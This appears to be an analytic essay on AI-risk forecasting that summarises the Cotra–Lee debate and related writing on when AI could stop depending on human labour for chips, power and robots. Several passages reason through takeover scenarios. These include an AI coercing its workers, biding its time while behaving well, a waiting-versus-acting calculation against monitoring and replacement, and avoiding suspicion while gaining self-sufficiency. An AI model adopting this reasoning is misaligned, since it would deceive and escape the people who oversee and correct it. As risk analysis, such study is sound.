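In their debate, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20.

Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or by the software that controls it. Cotra suspects that control is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more useful. Lee emphasises how much the human hand can feel and how precisely it moves. But he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

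Lee considers repairs as important as hands. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run the machines they inherited. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the equipment and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned through experience and not written down. A technician in Taiwan may know that one particular machine needs certain settings to prevent a fault.

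Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work because automating it would be profitable, or that more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first route requires access to the factories while the experts are still there. The second requires AI to learn efficiently from limited experience, because chip-making mistakes could use up scarce materials or damage equipment that is hard to replace. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore also a data shortage, and recordings of people folding clothes would not fix it.

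The last 1% of each job may be the hardest part to automate. Lee expects companies to build specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of the work and to hire people for the rest. Those people can't all live in one place. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. Other workers have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this variety of tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing together.

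Cotra also considers a route in which superintelligent AI develops small self-replicating machines with the help of human or robotic laboratories. Much of the argument about robot hands would not apply to this route, but it would need laboratory experiments, and Lee thinks it might take decades.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI systems depend on. In the debate with Lee, she asks how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Answering the question properly would require a detailed map of who does what in chip factories, power stations, mines and the companies that supply them.

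The number of human workers an AI needs affects how easily it could secure their labour. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might be able to find or coerce enough people. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands even with millions of robots, because the remaining jobs are so varied and scattered.

Suppose AI needs the work of 20 million people today. That number would have to halve about every eight months to fall to 1,000 in ten years. Growth in the AI population would make this harder. If robots took over 99% of the work, today's AI population would need only 200,000 people. But if that population then grew 100-fold and each AI still needed the same amount of human work, it would need 20 million people again. An AI trying to reduce its dependence on people might therefore have to limit its growth or run far fewer copies.

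### How long it would take to make enough robots

Suppose factories made 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and yearly output doubles every *T* years. Output then grows by a factor of *g* = 2^(1/*T*) each year. If no robot wears out, the total built after *n* years, counting from the start of 2025, is

16,000 × (*g*ⁿ − 1) / (*g* − 1).

If output doubles every year, *g* is 2. To reach ten million robots, 2ⁿ must equal 626, so *n* is about 9.3 years. The table gives the results for three doubling times.

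| Doubling time | Years to 100,000 robots | Years to ten million robots | Robots made in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 5.4 | 16.4 million |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 million |
| 12 months | 2.9 | 9.3 | 512,000 |

If 100,000 robot bodies were enough, factories would have built that many during 2027 in all three cases. Building ten million would take until 2030 in the fastest case, 2032 in the middle case and 2034 in the slowest. The slowest case matches IDC's forecast of just over 510,000 shipments in 2030. The middle case falls within the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by 2030 if demand surges. The fastest case would exceed 15 million a year, which they think would require things to go unusually well.

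Moderate wear makes little difference to the number of working robots while production is growing quickly. If output doubles every year and robots last three years, seven-eighths of all the robots ever built will still work. Very short lifespans would matter much more. In the debate, Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. Keeping 1,000 such robots working would take about 52,000 repairs or replacements a year, roughly the total number of humanoids that Counterpoint projected for 2026.

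The fewer robots a takeover needs, the more the data shortage could delay it. Suppose robots won't have learned enough varied manual work until the start of 2031, and robot production doubles every nine months. If a takeover needed ten million robots, the data would be ready before the robots were built, so the shortage would cause no delay. If it needed only 100,000, they would have been built by the middle of 2027, and the shortage would delay the takeover by about three and a half years.

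100,000 robots could not replace tens of millions of workers. The robots might guard data centres or repair the most important equipment while people did everything else. The estimate of 100,000 also assumes that an AI could gain control of every humanoid ever made, including those in showrooms and research laboratories.

### Whether dependence deters an AI

An AI with long-term aims would have a strong reason not to kill the people who keep it running, but much less reason not to take control of them, because they could keep working afterwards. Its dependence gives them bargaining power only if enough of them can stop work together and hold out against threats.

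A hostile AI might also wait. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes hostile AI systems as "mostly waiting for an opportunity", and behaving well while people increase their numbers and give them more responsibility. There might be warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions also have them and can still break out quickly when people see a chance to win.

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI could use human factories and computers until it had built its own. In a reply to Vermeer, Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI would not need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. A robot shortage might then delay extinction for decades without restoring people's control.

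*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, argues that AI and people depend on each other because chip factories cost $20 billion to $40 billion each and need experts nobody can replace. By its account, if AI caused mass unemployment, demand would collapse and the chip industry with it, so neither side could safely turn on the other. But an AI that controlled a government could order the factories to keep running without ordinary customers, though it would still need the experts' cooperation.

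Waiting has risks for the AI too. People might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with another model. Suppose its chance of success would be 50% now and 90% in five years, and people have a probability *q* of stopping it each year. Waiting is better if 0.9(1 − *q*)⁵ exceeds 0.5, which requires *q* to be below about 11%. Good monitoring and frequent replacement could therefore make waiting unattractive, though they might also lead the AI to act early, when people would have a better chance of stopping it.

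An AI would find it difficult to become self-sufficient in secret. AI Impacts points out that an AI could not be confident that it could run chip factories and power grids unless it had practised, and that people could detect this practice more easily than deception about its aims. The AI could avoid suspicion if companies were already training it to do that work.

### Whether people would finish the automation

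In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate their own work once AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would then delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If she is right, an AI could become self-sufficient just by doing the work these companies assign it.

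In the debate with Cotra, Lee questions whether automating the remaining work would be worthwhile, since chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and replacing the last workers would not necessarily make the machines run faster. Cotra answers that AI companies are already straining the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that the US lacks trained workers for new factories, which gives companies a reason to automate even where wages are a small part of the cost.

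Companies seeking profit could automate most of the work that people do, but not all of it. If a worker earns $40,000 a year and a robot for the same job costs $500,000 a year, a company would normally keep the worker. An AI that wanted independence from people might choose the robot anyway. Replacing 10,000 such workers would cost $5 billion a year, which an AI that controlled a large economy could easily afford. But a shortage of data on rare repairs could still delay the replacement, because the robots would have to be able to do the work.

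Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining people are. One test would be to run a mine, a chip factory or a power station without its staff for several months, including through breakdowns, and measure how much it still produced. This would be a better measure than job counts, because people may keep jobs that machines could already do.
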